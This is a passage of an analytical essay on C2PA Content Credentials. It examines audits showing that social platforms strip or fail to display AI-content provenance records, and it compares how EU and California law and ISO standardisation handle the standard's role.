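C2PA lets platforms keep or discard Content Credentials, and companies on its Steering Committee own several of the largest platforms. These companies have publicly promised to label AI-generated content. Journalists have tested the promises by posting AI-made pictures and videos and checking what other users could see.

### One clip on eight platforms

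The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The newspaper confirmed that the video carried a Content Credential issued by OpenAI, then posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers that anything was unusual about the video, in a description they had to click to open. The label there, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI.

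Steering Members owned four of the eight platforms: Google's YouTube, Meta's Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft's LinkedIn. TikTok was a General Member at the time, and the other three were Pinterest, Snapchat and X. A seat on the committee therefore did not affect whether the record survived. One clip is too few to estimate how often a platform labels AI videos, but it is better evidence of whether a platform strips the record, because a platform probably processes most uploads the same way.

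TikTok and LinkedIn fell short of their own commitments, having said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat appeared to have no ties to the standard. None of these companies broke a C2PA rule, and C2PA's earlier membership agreement did not oblige members to market products based on the standard.

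Google's spokesperson told the Post that adoption would take time and that Content Credentials were one part of its strategy. Andrew Jenks, then C2PA's executive chair, said the industry had to keep "evolving our approaches". The other platforms either did not reply or declined to comment on the record.

### Two audits of AI labels

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest did best but labelled only 55% of AI images. TikTok labelled videos made with its own AI tool and no others. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators, which poor coordination with other companies can hardly explain.

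Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, said many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. In those cases the platform has already done much of the technical work and has chosen not to display the result. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI asked companies to name any real technical obstacles so that others could help, and not to "use complexity as a shield for inaction".

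Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The table gives the results from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, with each owner's position in C2PA at the time.

| Platform | Owner | Owner on the Steering Committee? | AI content labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Microsoft | Yes | 67% |
| Pinterest | Pinterest | No | 67% |
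| YouTube | Google | Yes | About 50% |
| TikTok | TikTok | No (joined in July 2026) | About a third |
| Instagram | Meta | Yes | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was attaching C2PA records more consistently. But as a group, the companies that govern C2PA did no better than the other two. Pinterest matched LinkedIn and beat YouTube, and Meta's platform came last.

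IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) explains much of this pattern. LinkedIn read C2PA records, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI. It missed Meta's output, which carried the same information in an older kind of photo metadata. Instagram seemed to read the older metadata and ignore C2PA. Pinterest read both kinds but could not interpret Google's more complex C2PA records. LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised output from two of the three generators, which presumably explains their 67%.

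Google and OpenAI, both Steering Members, were also using different versions of the C2PA specification. This weakens the case for consortia, because their main purpose is to deliver a shared format. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, so the system can work when the generator and the platform match. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata, which sounds like a fairly easy fix.

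AI Forensics instead examined what people find when they search. On TikTok, about half of the content with AI imagery had a label. On Instagram, 23% did, but that is only three of 13 posts. These results are closer to what users encounter, but they are weaker evidence about C2PA because they include labels that people added to their own posts.

### Records that generators leave out

A platform cannot display a provenance record that the generator never attached. According to Indicator, Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai service, despite its seat on the Steering Committee. Other software can read Meta's older metadata to identify a picture as AI-made, but that metadata is unsigned, so anyone can change it without leaving a trace.

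OpenAI said that it attached Content Credentials to all Sora videos. The Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither these records nor the visible watermark. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that Sora's download button preserved the record, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without one. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which only downloads without a visible watermark contained the record. These were quick tests by individuals and point to different causes, but both found an ordinary way to save a Sora video without its record. People could therefore lose the record without trying to deceive anyone.

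### What the EU requires

The European Union now requires some of what C2PA leaves to its members. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, companies that provide AI systems for generating audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Under Article 50(4), organisations that use such systems must visibly disclose that a deepfake is artificial. They must do the same for AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

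Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. However, generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The duty to disclose deepfakes was not postponed. A company that breaks either rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

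The law mostly does not cover the companies that strip records. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, reports that the draft guidelines on Article 50 generally did not count platforms that merely host other people's content as users of an AI system. All eight platforms in the Post's test could probably remove the record again today without violating Article 50. The EU might still act against the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, which requires them to reduce systemic risks such as election disinformation. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label or risk 3% of turnover* (2026) notes that machine-readable marks can help them do so.

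### The EU's code of practice

Article 50 describes a result and lets companies choose the technique. A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, fills in the detail. For most content that can circulate online, it asks providers for at least two layers of marking:

- **Signed metadata:** a record of whether AI generated or altered the content, with a digital signature and a time-stamp.
- **An invisible watermark:** a backup in case the metadata is lost.

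The code therefore goes further than C2PA, which leaves watermarks optional. It also calls for providers to offer a free tool for detecting their own output, and to keep existing marks when someone feeds marked content into their AI system. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together, so that a journalist does not have to try each company's detector in turn.

The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) considers it the only technology that meets the criteria for signed metadata. If that is right, the code favours one consortium's standard in practice. A company could design its own signed format, but it would then have to persuade other companies to make their software read it. Consortia may get a further role, because one accepted way to make the detectors work together is a shared service run by a consortium.

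According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote the code after three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rights holders and governments. C2PA's members did not control the drafting, but industry could still influence the text through those consultations. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the same concern about industry influence on the AI Act's technical standards.

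Public-interest groups could at least criticise a draft. WITNESS (2026) objected that the second draft mentioned privacy in the measures on watermarks and fingerprinting, but not in the measure on signed metadata, which most companies would rely on. It thought the EU's general data protection law was not enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in a signed record. The final code encourages providers to leave privacy-sensitive details out of the signed metadata, and to store separately any that are strictly necessary or that a user asks for. WITNESS seems to have got some of what it wanted, though others may have asked for the same thing.

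The European Commission (2026) announced that about 190 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the code by the end of July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow it, while other companies have to prove compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. Signing is voluntary, but for a large company it is probably the easier choice.

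Google and Meta signed with similar reservations. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, cited Google's work on C2PA and its SynthID watermark, and warned against adding regulatory complexity while the technology was still changing. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026), Meta pointed to its work with C2PA and the Partnership on AI, and said that too many labels could overwhelm people. Meta's worry is reasonable, but the audits found far more missing labels than surplus ones.

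Meta will be a good test of whether the law achieves more than a committee seat did. The code requires signed metadata, so if meta.ai was still using unsigned metadata, as it did in March, Meta had to change it by 2 December to keep its commitment.

### What California requires

California has gone further than the EU by imposing duties on platforms. The California AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, originally covered only AI generators. In 2025 a second law, AB 853, added platforms and cameras and postponed the first duties from January to August 2026 to match the EU's timetable. They took effect on 2 August, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms.

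| Who must act | Main duties | From |
|---|---|---|
| AI generators with over a million monthly users | Embed a hidden disclosure that is very hard to remove, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| Platforms with over two million monthly users | Detect provenance records, show users what they contain, and not knowingly strip them | 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Embed a hidden disclosure by default in new products | 1 January 2028 |

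The hidden disclosure must give the provider's name, the AI system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier, as far as is feasible and reasonable. The law therefore requires large generators to name the model, which C2PA makes optional, but it does not prescribe a technique.

The section on platforms, by contrast, covers only records that comply with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body" (California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1*). It leaves the choice of format to standards bodies and the companies that adopt their work, and does not name C2PA. Platforms must tell users clearly and conspicuously whether a record exists, which AI system or device made the content, and whether the record has a digital signature. YouTube's notice in the Post's test was hidden in the description and would almost certainly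 not meet this requirement. Users must also be able to inspect the record on the platform, in a downloaded copy or through a link.

These duties apply only to "system provenance data", which nobody could reasonably link to a particular user. The law therefore does not require platforms to display a name that an editing program has added to the record, which gives some protection to someone who films police violence.

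The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If a court treated a platform's failure to display records as one violation a day, a full year's penalties would total about $1.8 million, which is trivial for Google or Meta. If it counted every unlabelled picture separately, the total could be enormous. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is a more obvious threat to a large company, but it does not apply to platforms that only host content.

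### How the platform duties got weaker

Unlike C2PA's working drafts, AB 853's history is public, so anyone can see how the platform duties changed. An early version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 853*, required platforms to retain "any available provenance data". By May 2025, the bill prohibited them from stripping any system provenance data or digital signature, with no exceptions for feasibility. It also covered advertising networks and web browsers.

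The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025) lists the California Initiative on Technology and Democracy as the bill's sponsor and Consumer Reports among its supporters. Several industry associations, including the Consumer Technology Association, opposed the bill. The Senate then postponed the platform duties until 2027, removed advertising networks and limited the duties to records that follow widely adopted specifications. The ban on stripping became a ban on "knowingly" doing so, where technically feasible. The final definition of a platform also omits browsers.

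Industry opposition followed the strict draft, and the final text was softer. Critics of C2PA suspect that much the same happens in its committees. This sequence does not prove capture, because some of the changes have a practical justification (a platform cannot preserve a format that its software does not recognise) and the timing does not show which changes the industry associations requested.

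Even the weakened law is stricter than C2PA's specification. It requires platforms to display records and prohibits knowingly removing them, while C2PA does neither. This is fairly strong evidence that a legislature can impose requirements on incumbents that their own consortium has not, even when industry lobbies against them. However, C2PA's common format probably made the law easier to write.

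Another bill followed in 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026), copyright owners had complained privately that letting users download content with its provenance record might encourage piracy. The committee proposed letting platforms offer a download of the record alone. It also wanted to prohibit platforms from stripping the record when users download content, since a ban on stripping it from uploads might not cover downloads.

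### The ISO route

California's law does not make clear whether C2PA is an "established standards-setting body". The Senate committee's analysis mentions C2PA, so legislators evidently knew about it. But a platform that wanted to avoid the duty could argue that a young private coalition does not qualify. That argument would be much harder to make if ISO published C2PA's specification.

In 2024, C2PA submitted a text for fast-track adoption as ISO 22144. C2PA's Steering Committee controls the specification, so it presumably decides which version to offer. National standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, then vote on the text. Under ISO's general rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the responsible committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons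 do not count.

National bodies can request changes in comments attached to their votes. In principle, they could demand that validators check for revoked certificates. But they are more likely to correct details, because companies have already implemented the text in products. C2PA could also ignore a change it disliked and keep developing its own version, leaving companies to decide which text to follow.

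ISO adoption would add some outside scrutiny, mostly at the end of the process. It would not give WITNESS or a small newspaper a vote, though they could have some influence if their national body listened to them. But it would make C2PA's text easier for governments to cite in laws and contracts.

### Laws that depend on a consortium's text

Weakening the C2PA standard would have different legal effects in the EU and California. Suppose C2PA stopped requiring tools to record when AI has altered part of a photograph. In the EU, a company whose AI system substantially alters photographs would still have to mark the results, and would need another way to do it. In California, large AI generators would still have to add their own disclosure. But platforms might no longer have to display it if it no longer followed a widely adopted specification, so C2PA's members could narrow the law without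 a vote by legislators.

A law that describes a result, as the EU's does, protects the public better against this, but it is harder to enforce because someone has to decide whether a watermark is "robust". Garina points out that there are no widely accepted benchmarks yet, so companies will at first rely on their own tests. Under California's approach, a regulator has the simpler task of checking whether the platform kept and showed a record in a recognised format.

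C2PA's trust list could also matter legally. California requires platforms to disclose provenance data that "reliably indicates" that an AI system or a camera produced the content. A platform might reasonably treat only records from signers on C2PA's trust list as reliable. A photograph from an approved phone would then get a label, while one signed with a community newspaper's own certificate might not. Through its conformance programme, which no public authority supervises, C2PA would in effect decide whose pictures benefit from the law.

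The law also gives platforms a stronger reason to use their veto in C2PA. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all own platforms that probably fall under the California rules, and any three of them can block a new version that would add to their legal duties. Weakening the existing text would be harder, since they would need five more votes.

The largest companies may not even need to vote against a stricter version. California's duties extend only to specifications that are "widely adopted". If C2PA published a stricter version and these companies kept using the old one, the new version might never meet that test, and they would remain free to ignore it even though the law is compulsory. According to the CalMatters summary of AB 2713, the bill would have made the limit explicit by stating that platforms need not act on records that do not comply with such specifications.

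It is too early to measure the laws' effect. The improvements that Indicator found in March 2026 came before any of these duties applied, though companies may have been preparing for them. In October 2025, the Post had noted that OpenAI and Google kept their detectors for AI-made content from the public. The first evidence since California began to require free detectors from large generators is discouraging. Ten days after the requirement took effect, Indicator reported that it had found detectors at only six of the thirteen companies it checked, and that it had fooled all but one of those detectors.
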